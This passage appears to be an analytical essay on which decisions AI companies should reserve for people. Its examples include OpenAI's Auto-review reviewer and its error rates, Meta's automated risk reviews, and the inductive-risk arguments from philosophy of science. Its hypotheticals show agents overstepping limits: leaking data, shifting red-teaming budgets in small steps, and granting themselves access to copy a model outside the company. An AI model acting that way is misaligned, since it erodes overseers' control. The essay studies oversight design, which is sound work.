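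An average level for a whole company can also mislead. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and online search, used a similar scale to rate how autonomously AI worked on the project. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above 3. Pistillo and colleagues warn that company-wide figures can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and reports that AI leads 26% of the tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people making the choices in between, or it might lead all ten tasks in two of the lines and six tasks elsewhere.

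### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer where it can read files, edit the ones in one folder and run local commands. Until April 2026 it had to ask the user before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page, unless the user switched to a mode that enforced no limits. OpenAI then added Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers these requests in the user's place.

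*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of AI review using 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. Under the old system, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The AI reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users had 3 decisions to make instead of 720.

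The reviewer made 720 narrow decisions, each about whether one action should go ahead, given what the user had asked for, the security policy and the likely effects.

People at OpenAI had already made several broader decisions. They set the limits of the sandbox, which meant that 9,280 actions needed no approval. They chose which harms the reviewer should block, such as leaking or deleting data or weakening security settings. They also chose which model would do the reviewing and set it to a low level of reasoning, although more powerful models had been better at spotting risks and understanding what users wanted. A stronger reviewer would presumably have been slower or more expensive.

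They also accepted an error rate. OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial examples of an agent going too far in pursuing its task, for instance by making an irreversible change. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of these actions. In tests where an outsider had planted harmful instructions, it blocked 99.3% of the main kinds of attack.

The harm from the missed actions depends on how often agents attempt them. If one request in a thousand went too far, a company whose agents made 720,000 requests would face 720 such attempts, and about 70 would get past the reviewer. An AI could estimate these numbers, but somebody has to decide whether letting agents work without interruption is worth 70 harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues make value judgments of this kind when they write that the reviewer was "conservative enough for our security teams" and unobtrusive enough for the company's research.

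The old system had errors too. Some users approved commands they didn't understand, and a sizeable minority had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python". OpenAI gave no error rate for users to compare with the reviewer's. If users missed more than one dangerous action in ten, Auto-review made Codex safer as well as faster, and adopting it was an easy choice.

If everyone knew that the reviewer handled these requests better than users did, there would be little reason to make a user approve each download, so the case for those 720 approvals rests mostly on accuracy. The decision to adopt Auto-review is different because it determines how many errors are tolerable and who may suffer from them. Someone who turns it on at home mainly risks their own files and can consent to that, but the agent might also damage a website whose owner hasn't consented.

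Adopting the system also makes it harder to check later. OpenAI tested whether the reviewer was too strict by giving it requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. Users now answer few requests, so there are far fewer decisions to compare a future reviewer with. To keep making this comparison, a company will have to ask people to judge some requests that the AI could have handled alone.

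### Meta's risk reviews

Meta uses AI in a decision made closer to launch. NPR reported that internal documents it had obtained showed Meta planned to automate 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, called this a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

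According to Sherman, people write down the decisions they can make in advance, and a system then applies them. A product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them before launch. For example, people might write rules on when a product has to delete data, and the system would apply them to each new product before a final human review. The process is meant for questions that don't need a "nuanced discussion". People handle problems that the automated review flags and matters that the rules don't cover.

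NPR's figure and Sherman's statement could both be true. If 90% of reviews are routine, AI could complete them by applying decisions that people had already made. But Sherman's statement also depends on how well the system recognises the reviews that are not routine. Suppose Meta has one rule about location data and another about teenagers' accounts, and a team proposes an app that shows teenagers where their friends are. A system that applied each rule separately might approve the app, although nobody had considered the combination. The AI would then in effect have made a risk decision, because it treated a hard question as routine.

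Sherman's claim would be harder for OpenAI to make about Auto-review. A rule that a product must delete data after thirty days leaves little to interpret, but Auto-review has to judge for itself whether a possible harm is serious.

### Is it enough to write the rule?

Meta's approach suggests an objection to the claim that people must make certain decisions. If people write a rule and an AI applies it correctly, the resulting decisions already belong to those people. They could set the acceptable risk, list the permitted actions, and then make no further decisions for years while the AI works.

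Governments have long delegated decisions in a similar way. Legislators can't assess every chemical or medicine, so they create expert agencies to make detailed rules. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from administrative law, the law that controls such agencies. Like an advanced AI, an agency knows more about its subject than those who created it, and it may stop pursuing the purpose they gave it.

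When Congress gives an agency power, American law requires it to also give an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. On questions of major importance, Congress must also be extremely explicit that it is delegating the decision. The agency must give its true reasons for what it does and can't substitute better ones afterwards. Judges who don't understand the science can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence. Agencies generally also have to announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments, and Caputo thinks an AI that makes governance decisions should have to do the same.

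Auto-review has something like an intelligible principle, which is to block actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, while taking account of what the user asked for. The major questions requirement would add a useful limit. Suppose an agent asks to run a command that starts a $50 million training run. The command goes outside the sandbox, so the reviewer is supposed to handle the request. But the people who adopted Auto-review wanted to spare users from approving downloads, and probably never meant to delegate a decision this large. Under Caputo's approach, the reviewer would need explicit authority over training runs before it could approve one.

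The duty to give reasons would also change the system. When Auto-review refuses a request, it explains why, so that Codex can look for a safer method. Explaining approvals is even more important, because a wrong approval can allow harm. The system would have to give its real reasons, which an AI's written reasoning may not reveal. Caputo hopes that better methods for examining AI systems will eventually reveal more about their reasons than we can learn about a human agency's.

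Administrative law is a less reliable guide on how precise a delegation must be. The US Supreme Court struck down two laws in 1935 for delegating too much power without guidance, then upheld very broad delegations for decades. A company could follow those later rulings by telling an AI to approve whatever is "in the public interest", which would leave nearly every value judgment to the AI. Caputo presents the analysis as preliminary and accepts that the comparison doesn't always fit.

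### An AI proposes a threshold

One example from Caputo is setting the thresholds at which a company must carry out a comprehensive safety evaluation. This is hard because the thresholds depend on what models can do, who might misuse them and how the risks differ between fields such as biology and hacking. Caputo suggests people could give an AI clear guidance and let it do the research and propose a threshold. An accountable person might still need to accept or reject the proposal.

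Suppose the guidance is to catch dangerous biological abilities early without evaluating every minor update. The company currently runs a full evaluation if a model's score on a quick biology test has risen by 20 points since the last one. The AI predicts that this threshold would miss 10% of dangerous models. It proposes a 10-point threshold, which would require five full evaluations a year and miss 4% of dangerous models.

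Omar, who gives more weight to a disaster than most of his colleagues do, has to accept or reject the AI's proposal of a 10-point threshold. He would have preferred 5 points, which would mean twelve evaluations a year and miss only 1%, but the AI didn't propose that. Rejecting the proposal would leave the threshold at 20, so he accepts it. Omar has made a real decision and can answer for it, but the AI determined most of the outcome by choosing what to propose.

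The company could fix this by requiring the AI to present several thresholds, with the predicted cost and misses for each. Omar could then choose 5 points, and Ruth might choose 10. The AI would still do nearly all of the work. People have more control when they can choose among options than when they can only accept or reject one proposal, and choosing takes them only a little longer.

Caputo is more cautious about critical risk thresholds. People might have to design these themselves, or give an AI substantial instruction and oversight while it does so. The same would apply to the use of autonomous AI in the military.

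### Three rules

Engin and colleagues reply to the objection that writing the rule is enough. They accept that people can delegate many decisions this way, but not those in the Non-Delegable Core, which they say must stay under human authority. They argue that people can't fully specify such decisions in advance, and that when an AI applies a principle to circumstances the people who wrote it didn't anticipate, those people haven't made the decision. They cite H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a toy one.

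The strength of the reply depends on the rule. Suppose a company decides that an agent may spend up to $500 of computing power on an experiment without asking. If the agent spends $499, the company has decided that this is allowed, just as if it had approved the experiment's budget directly. The agent only has to compare two numbers, so the company has left it nothing to decide. The objection therefore succeeds in this case, and Engin and colleagues don't need to deny it.

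Auto-review's instruction to block serious harm is much vaguer. An agent might ask to delete three weeks of test records that nobody has opened, and the instruction doesn't specify whether losing them would be serious. The reviewer has to decide, and after thousands of such cases its decisions will determine what "serious" means in practice. In a broader set of OpenAI's tests with planted instructions, which also covered deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer blocked only 90.2% of the harmful actions. But it let most of the others through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

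That agreement is reassuring, but the researchers could check it only by judging the cases themselves. A company could do the same by having people review a sample of borderline cases each month and add their answers to the policy, which would gradually make the vague rule more precise. This seems good enough for test records, since a few wrong deletions won't do much harm before somebody corrects the policy. It isn't good enough for releasing a dangerous model, because the correction would come too late.

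The reply is most convincing when a rule has a result its authors never considered. Suppose an agent may not send company data outside the company. While testing software, it discovers a flaw that could shut down equipment at a hospital that night, and the hospital's engineers would need the test data to fix it. Patients may die if the agent obeys the rule, which was written with trade secrets in mind, but if it makes an exception, it has made a moral decision that nobody delegated to it.

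People can expect some cases to surprise them, so they could add a rule that the agent must stop and ask a person if a situation is unlike those they had in mind. Auto-review already asks the user in a few cases, and Meta sends people the questions that its rules don't cover. With such a rule, the agent would ask about the hospital, and a person would decide.

This solution depends on someone being available to answer and on the AI being accurate, since it will never ask about a case it wrongly considers routine. But even a perfectly accurate AI would sometimes have to refer a case to people, so some later human decisions are needed, contrary to the original objection. A weaker version of the objection still holds, which is that people may need to make very few later decisions if they write precise rules where they can, review how the AI applies the vague ones and answer when it refers a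 new kind of case.

### Many small approvals

A company can also delegate a great deal without ever deciding to. Suppose its safety team approves any new permission for its agents that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious accident. If the team approves twenty such permissions over two years, together they could add 0.4 percentage points. The team might have refused that increase if somebody had proposed it all at once.

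The total risk of an agent's permissions could be higher than the sum of their individual risks. An agent that can both read customers' messages and contact people outside the company could do serious harm by leaking those messages. With only the first permission, it is unlikely to leak them, and with only the second, it has no customer data to leak. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and a team that considers only the newest permission may not notice which pairs are dangerous.

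Requiring human approval for large changes doesn't prevent this. In another of Caputo's examples, an AI distributes a company's red-teaming resources, meaning the people and computing power the company uses to attack its own systems in search of weaknesses. People would have to approve any huge shift. If the threshold were more than 10% of the budget in a month, an AI that moved 5% a month from biology to hacking could move 40% in eight months without anyone's approval.

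When a company expands an AI system's autonomy in small steps, each step produces evidence about whether the next is safe, and the company can reverse a small mistake more easily than a large one. OpenAI, for example, used Auto-review internally before offering it to others. A company that gave its agents twenty new permissions on the same day would be more reckless than one that added them over two years.

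But steps become harder to reverse as people come to depend on them. By the end of April 2026, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the text processed by the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, and its share was growing. If OpenAI went back to manual approval, its staff would again face hundreds of interruptions for every 10,000 actions, which would often make long background tasks impossible. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, but they say that agents can't yet be trusted that far and that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Even so, the company could reach that goal by repeatedly improving the reviewer, without anyone ever deciding that agents should have those permissions.

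Engin and colleagues describe a similar problem in government. A social media platform's decision to remove one post rarely matters much, but millions of such decisions can change what a whole society gets to read. They argue that people don't have to take part in every small decision, but that an institution must monitor the overall pattern and have the power to correct it. In an AI company, that would mean making someone responsible for the total autonomy of its agents, as well as for each new permission.

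Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. This would show whether autonomy was growing, but monitoring alone wouldn't give the evaluators the power to reduce it.

Another safeguard would be to have all of an agent's permissions expire together, say every January, unless a named person renewed the whole set. That person would then have to consider the total at least once a year. The company would also need a reason to keep each permission, whereas usually it needs a reason to remove one. Even if renewal became a formality, everyone would know who was responsible for it.

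### Which decisions have companies reserved for people?

AI companies have made few clear promises about which decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic comes closest by stating in its stock-market filing that it is considering human approval of "certain decisions", but that does not commit it to requiring approval. Its policy requires its leaders to approve its Risk Reports, though the company could change that policy. Sherman's statement about Meta, and OpenAI's account of how people direct its research, describe what people do now. Neither company has promised that this will continue when AI is more capable.

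Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions reserved for humans. Besides launches, training runs and the oversight of agents, the list could include decisions to scale up experiments, to use a partly trained model as the basis for further development, to pause or continue work after a risk assessment, and to retire or replace a model.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report any case in which an AI made a decision reserved for humans. Epoch AI's list of research tasks isn't enough for this purpose by itself. It includes choices such as which experiment to run next but, as Pistillo and colleagues note, omits safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

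Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, contains more detailed limits on autonomy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the code's Human Control Requirements, which apply to Microsoft's own models. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not set its own goals, expand its access, hide records of its actions from human auditors or continue working after its authorisation expires. Businesses that use the models can customise them in other ways, but neither they nor their users can override these requirements. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

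The requirement to stop when authorisation expires would support a yearly renewal of permissions. The ban on expanding access would prevent an agent from gradually acquiring new permissions for itself, but permissions could still accumulate if people approve each new one and nobody considers the total.

These requirements also don't specify which decisions Microsoft's own staff must make. A model must stay within the scope that people have authorised, but the requirements don't by themselves limit what people may authorise. If a manager authorised a model to approve launches, the model could apparently do so and still comply. The draft is therefore quite different from the list that Pistillo and colleagues want. It mainly protects people from an AI that takes authority nobody gave it, whereas a list of reserved decisions would also stop a company from giving away too much authority.

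Microsoft goes further by reserving some personal decisions for people even when they want to delegate them. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the tests that will accompany Microsoft's code. One checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. If a user asked the model to decide whether they should leave their spouse, for example, it would presumably have to decline. This restriction is easier to defend if the model might give bad advice than if it reliably knew what the user would want, because in the second case Microsoft would be overriding the user's own choice about how to decide.

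Microsoft's draft code of conduct has no effect on current models, and the company hasn't yet trained any models on it. Microsoft planned to revise the draft by the end of 2026, after a six-week public consultation, and use the new version to guide development from 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked the public where the wording was "too loose to evaluate". The phrase "authorised scope" may be one example. If a user asks a model to "fix the website", people could disagree about whether that includes permission to delete old pages, so the model would have to decide how much authority it had.

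A list of decisions reserved for people would need to include changes to AI agents' permissions. Suppose a company promised that people would approve every launch but let an AI manage access to its computers. The AI could give agents permission to copy a new model to servers outside the company, and the model could be in use elsewhere before anyone asked for approval to launch it. The list would also need to include changes to the list itself, or an AI with authority over company policy could remove the other items.

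## Do the AI reviewers' findings already contain value judgments?

On the view that people must make certain decisions, AI reviewers supply the evidence and people choose. That division works only if the reviewers can report evidence without making some of the choices themselves. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that this is often impossible, because anyone who reports a finding has first judged how much evidence is enough. If they are right, executives who rely on AI findings let AI make some of their choices.

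### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known version of the argument is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. The drug needs much stronger evidence than the buckles, because a mistake about it could kill someone. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a factual claim.

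Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis is part of the research, so even a scientist with no biases has to decide how much evidence is enough. Defenders of neutral science had answers to the more familiar points that scientists have biases and that their interests affect what they study. They replied that scientists should try to overcome their biases and that they choose a topic before the research begins, but neither reply addresses Rudner's argument.

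The same is true of an AI reviewer that reports a model is safe. A more capable reviewer would gather stronger evidence and face fewer close calls, but as long as any doubt remained, its verdict would depend on how much doubt was tolerable.

### A strict reviewer and a lenient one

Suppose a company's staff and AI agents propose 1,000 changes to its code in a week, and 10 of the changes are flawed. A strict AI reviewer catches 9 of the flaws but raises 90 false alarms, each of which takes an engineer some time to check. A lenient reviewer catches 6 and raises 10 false alarms.

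Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between the two reviewers. The strict one makes 91 mistakes (a missed flaw and 90 false alarms) and the lenient one makes 14, but a reviewer that approved everything without looking would make only 10. It scores best because counting mistakes treats a missed flaw as no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone believes.

The strict reviewer catches three more flaws than the lenient one and raises 80 more false alarms, or about 27 for each extra flaw. The company should choose the strict reviewer if a missed flaw does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time, choosing the lenient reviewer implies that catching another flaw is worth less than about 27 hours of work, even if nobody at the company has calculated this. The choice also affects outsiders, since the company pays for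 the engineers' time but a missed flaw might expose its customers' messages.

A reviewer that caught 9 flaws with only 10 false alarms would be better than either of these, however bad it was to miss a flaw. But the company could still make it stricter or more lenient, so it would again have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra flaw caught, as it would with any reviewer that sometimes made mistakes.

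### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting it, and let other people decide how to act. One of his examples is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be more certain that the vaccine is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist applies the standard for children, the vet may reject vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

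The company could do something similar with its code reviewers. If the strict reviewer flags everything that the lenient one flags, their alarms sort the changes into three groups, each with its own probability of a flaw:

| Changes | Number | Flawed | Chance of a flaw | Worth checking if a missed flaw costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 1.7 false alarms |
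| Only the strict reviewer flags | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 27 false alarms |
| Neither flags | 901 | 1 | 0.1% | 900 false alarms |

A team that maintains a script for tidying log files might decide that missing a flaw is as bad as five false alarms, and check only the changes that both reviewers flag. A team that maintains the software restricting what AI agents can do might decide that missing a flaw is as bad as 2,000 false alarms, and check every change. Both teams can use the same probabilities, and people rather than AI reviewers choose how cautious to be.

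Some AI reviewers, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, can't leave the choice until later because they have to allow or block each request immediately. People could still decide beforehand how cautious such a system should be, if it has a setting they can see and change.

Rudner had already objected to the idea that scientists might only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3.6% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3.6%, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest difficulties for his view, which also needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He thought such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but that even then it wouldn't follow that scientists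 should accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey's reply is more plausible for software than for a human scientist. An AI reviewer might produce probabilities without accepting any hypothesis, much as a thermometer displays a temperature without accepting one about the weather. But a company that uses these probabilities relies on them being calibrated, just as anyone who uses a thermometer relies on it being right. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 4% of the changes that the reviewer gives a 4% chance of being flawed turn out to be flawed.

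The company can never be completely sure of the long-run rate of flaws, because three flaws in 83 changes is a small sample. The rate could easily be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. At 1%, checking these changes would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw did more harm than 99 false alarms, compared with nine at 10%. Somebody has to judge whether the estimate of 3.6% is good enough to use, and that depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

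Rudner was therefore right that a value judgment remains, but it is a smaller one. People can make it when they decide how much testing the reviewer needs, so the reviewer doesn't have to make it for every change.

### Choices that come before the number

Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion. Researchers testing whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, for example, have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, so the researchers face the same trade-off as the company with two code reviewers. A larger study could reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

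Classifying the results can be just as difficult. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. The study became central to the regulation of dioxin. A pathologist re-examined slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and seven more did so at the request of the paper industry in 1990. The original examination and the two later ones produced different tumour counts from the same slides.

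The 1990 panel used a new classification system that was supposed to be clearer, but its members still disagreed, so they resorted to voting and described agreement among four of the seven as a consensus. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will miss few real cancers but may cause needlessly strict regulation, while one who counts none may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 results. Someone who saw only the final tumour rates wouldn't know how much they depended on how the borderline cases were classified.

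Scientists can often limit this problem by not telling the pathologist which animals received the chemical, so that any leniency applies equally to both groups. That couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. AI reviewers may have a similar problem if they can recognise which model wrote a transcript.

AI reviewers classify transcripts much as the pathologists classified slides. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 transcripts to find out how often a model deceives its users. The model plainly lies in 50 of them, and in another 200 it leaves out something the user would have wanted to know. The rate of deception is 0.5% if only the lies count and 2.5% if the omissions count too. Both figures are accurate, so better evidence about the transcripts wouldn't show which one to use. The choice is harder because calling the model's behaviour "deception" criticises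 it as well as describing it.

Someone also has to choose which harms to test for. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a company's early planning determines which impacts it emphasises, whom it consults and how it measures success. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A reviewer could correctly report that a model gives little help with hacking or biological weapons, even if the model makes fraud much easier.

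Rating severity involves similar choices. If a company's scale covers only deaths and financial losses, a model that helps stalkers find their victims might get a low score. Even the code reviewers' probabilities depend on what the company counts as a flaw. If it also counted changes that expose users' email addresses, there might be 15 flaws instead of 10.

Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but aren't evidence themselves. A pathologist shouldn't count fewer tumours because they hope dioxin is harmless. In the same way, an AI reviewer shouldn't lower its estimate of a model's risk because the launch seems likely to do a lot of good.

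She does think scientists have to make many of these value judgments themselves, because the officials who use their results never hear about most of them. If the same applied to AI reviewers, they would be making value judgments about other people's safety that nobody had authorized them to make.

### Stating the doubts

Gregor Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid making these judgments. He wants findings to be neutral because he thinks legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should choose a democracy's collective goals. Others want people to make launch decisions for much the same reason. Betz grants that scientists have to make value judgments when the evidence is uncertain and they must give a plain answer, such as the exact dose below which dioxin is safe.

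But Betz says scientists can hedge instead. They can report a range, show the results under several models, or state what follows if one accepts a certain chance of error. The reviewer with 10,000 transcripts could report that the rate of deception is 0.5% excluding omissions and 2.5% including them, and people could then decide whether omissions matter.

In a 2009 book, Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until no serious doubt is left. The weak claim "We have not been able to refute this" can be as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic, and policymakers rely on facts like that without worrying about inductive risk.

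His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, ranging from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what they can say in each. Authors who know only whether a quantity will rise or fall can report that without inventing a figure. AI safety reports could do the same. Reviewers who know that a model makes an attack more likely, but not how much more, could report only that, since an estimate such as 0.1% would be a guess.

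Weak claims may not help anyone decide. A reviewer could truthfully report that any powerful model might cause a catastrophe, but that wouldn't help a company choose between two such models. Betz acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and treats value-free reporting as an ideal to work toward.

A report can also contain only so much hedging. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, if a company's risk form has boxes for low, medium and high, a reviewer that places a risk on the border between two of them must still tick one, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

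AI reviewers could come closer to Betz's ideal than human scientists can. Regulators waited twelve years for the third examination of the rat slides, whereas an AI reviewer might grade 10,000 transcripts overnight under ten definitions of deception. But it could vary only the assumptions somebody had thought of. If it produced hundreds of alternative results, someone would also have to choose which to show the executives, and that choice could affect their decision.

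### How American regulators drew the line

The US government has tried to separate evidence from choice in chemical regulation for more than forty years. By the early 1980s, its decisions about substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had become bitterly controversial. Some critics wanted to move risk assessment from the regulators to a separate organisation.

The formaldehyde case described by Deborah Mayo (1988) in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk* shows why. After the Reagan administration took office, the EPA's new head was due to sign a recommendation on formaldehyde, but new staff reassessed the evidence instead. They erased the highest estimates of risk, played down the studies that had found a danger in rats and emphasised studies of people that had found none. If they thought regulation would cost too much, they could have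 argued that openly and left the estimates alone.

Congress asked for a study of the problem, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The council defined risk assessment as using the facts to determine the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as weighing the policy options, including their social and economic effects, and choosing one. It told agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two.

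The council recognized that risk assessments involved choices. Where data were lacking, assessors had to make assumptions, for instance about how to estimate the effects of a low dose from those of a high one. The council called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from choices about regulation. It recommended that agencies set these assumptions in advance through uniform guidelines, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. It also recommended that agencies explain their assumptions in writing and have independent scientists review major assessments.

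The council rejected the proposal for a separate organisation. Assessors and regulators needed to communicate, and moving the assessors elsewhere wouldn't solve the basic problem, a lack of data.

Later reports gave affected people a role in the assessment itself. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) found that even describing a risk involves complex, value-laden judgments. It called for dialogue between experts and affected citizens, who may have essential information experts lack. Residents near a factory might know, for example, that children play in a stream the analysts assumed nobody used. The National Academies also warned that analysts' judgments about how to define a problem or which outcomes to consider can lead to mistrust and conflict.

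The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) put more emphasis on planning. According to the trade publication EHS Today, it recommended that the EPA define the options clearly at the start. Decision-makers, assessors and affected groups would then consider whether the planned assessment would address the problem.

The distinction between assessment and management survived these revisions. The council described the 2009 report as a complement to the 1983 report, and placed the earlier concepts within a broader framework for making decisions. The EPA also wrote in a history of its work that it still used the 1983 principles. The main change was that affected people were supposed to help frame the assessment as well as respond to its results. An AI company could similarly consult outsiders about which harms to test for before its AI reviewers begin.

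The National Academies found in 2009 that uncertainty still led to conflicting interpretations and gridlock, so this history doesn't show that a clear distinction ends disputes.

### The night before the Challenger launch

If every finding involves some judgment, decision-makers can also use that as an excuse to ignore evidence they dislike and substitute their own judgment.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reported later that year on a teleconference held the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rings wouldn't seal properly in the unusually cold weather forecast. The company initially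 recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest previous launch.

NASA managers challenged this, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, a senior executive, said they had to make a management decision. Mason then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the other managers decided to support the launch, and Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended going ahead.

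Weighing a delay against a risk was a proper job for managers, but they changed the company's answer to an engineering question without any new engineering evidence. The commission concluded that they did this to accommodate a major customer. They didn't tell NASA that the seals might fail and that they considered the risk worth taking. The officials who gave the final approval didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

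The evidence had looked mixed because O-rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones. But the participants hadn't compared the launches that damaged O-rings with those that didn't. The commission did, and found damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that temperature. The managers could have learned this without making any value judgment.

The teleconference also involved inductive risk. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas contractors normally had to prove it was safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, requiring proof of danger means the shuttle flies instead of staying on the ground. Choosing what must be proved is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, but nobody seems to have openly decided to change the usual rule.

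An executive at an AI company could make a similar mistake. If AI reviewers estimated a 1% chance of a serious accident, the executive might dismiss the figure as overcautious and approve the launch. To prevent this, the company could require anyone who overrides a finding to state whether they dispute it or accept the risk. To dispute it, the executive would have to give evidence that others could check, such as the reviewers' record of false alarms. Accepting the risk wouldn't require such evidence, but the executive would have to take responsibility for the 1% chance.

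### Does the distinction survive?

The distinction between evidence and choice holds even if AI reviewers make hundreds of value judgments before anyone sees their report, though it may then seem pointless to insist that a person makes the last one. The argument from inductive risk itself depends on a difference between facts and values, because a mistake can do harm only if there is a fact to be mistaken about. The stiffness of the Challenger's O-rings, for example, didn't depend on what the managers thought of a delay. Similarly, once a company has defined a flaw, whether a piece of code contains one doesn't depend on what anybody wants, although the decision to flag it may.

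The distinction seems to be a matter of degree. Counting a program's crashes involves little value judgment, while measuring a rate of deception involves more. Stamenkovic (2023) argues in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, but not expect to eliminate it. Reporting probabilities and alternative definitions would help AI reviewers do this, though they probably couldn't remove the influence completely, however capable they became. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

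The case for human decisions doesn't require AI reviewers' findings to be free of values, as long as people have authority over those values. How strict a code reviewer should be is a value judgment, but if people make that choice, the reviewer applies their judgment and not its own. Under this division of roles, AI reviewers may carry out analysis that depends on values, while people set those values and can change them.

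People couldn't approve every value judgment in a large evaluation, but they could focus on those that might change the decision. Suppose a company will release a model only if its rate of deception is below 3%. The model in the earlier example would pass at either 0.5% or 2.5%, so nobody would need to settle whether omissions count as deception. If the limit were 1%, the release would depend on that definition, and a person should choose it. AI reviewers could identify such cases by repeating their analysis under different assumptions and reporting which ones change the decision.

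This wouldn't reveal assumptions that nobody thought to vary. An AI reviewer might follow all its instructions and still tend to overlook certain borderline transcripts because of its training. People can't exercise authority over a value judgment they don't know about. They can reduce the problem by deciding what counts as a harm and how to treat borderline cases before the reviewers begin, and by checking a sample of the results. If they leave all of this to the AI reviewers, they control only part of the launch decision, even if a person approves every launch.

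## Do people decide, or do they sign what the AI recommends?

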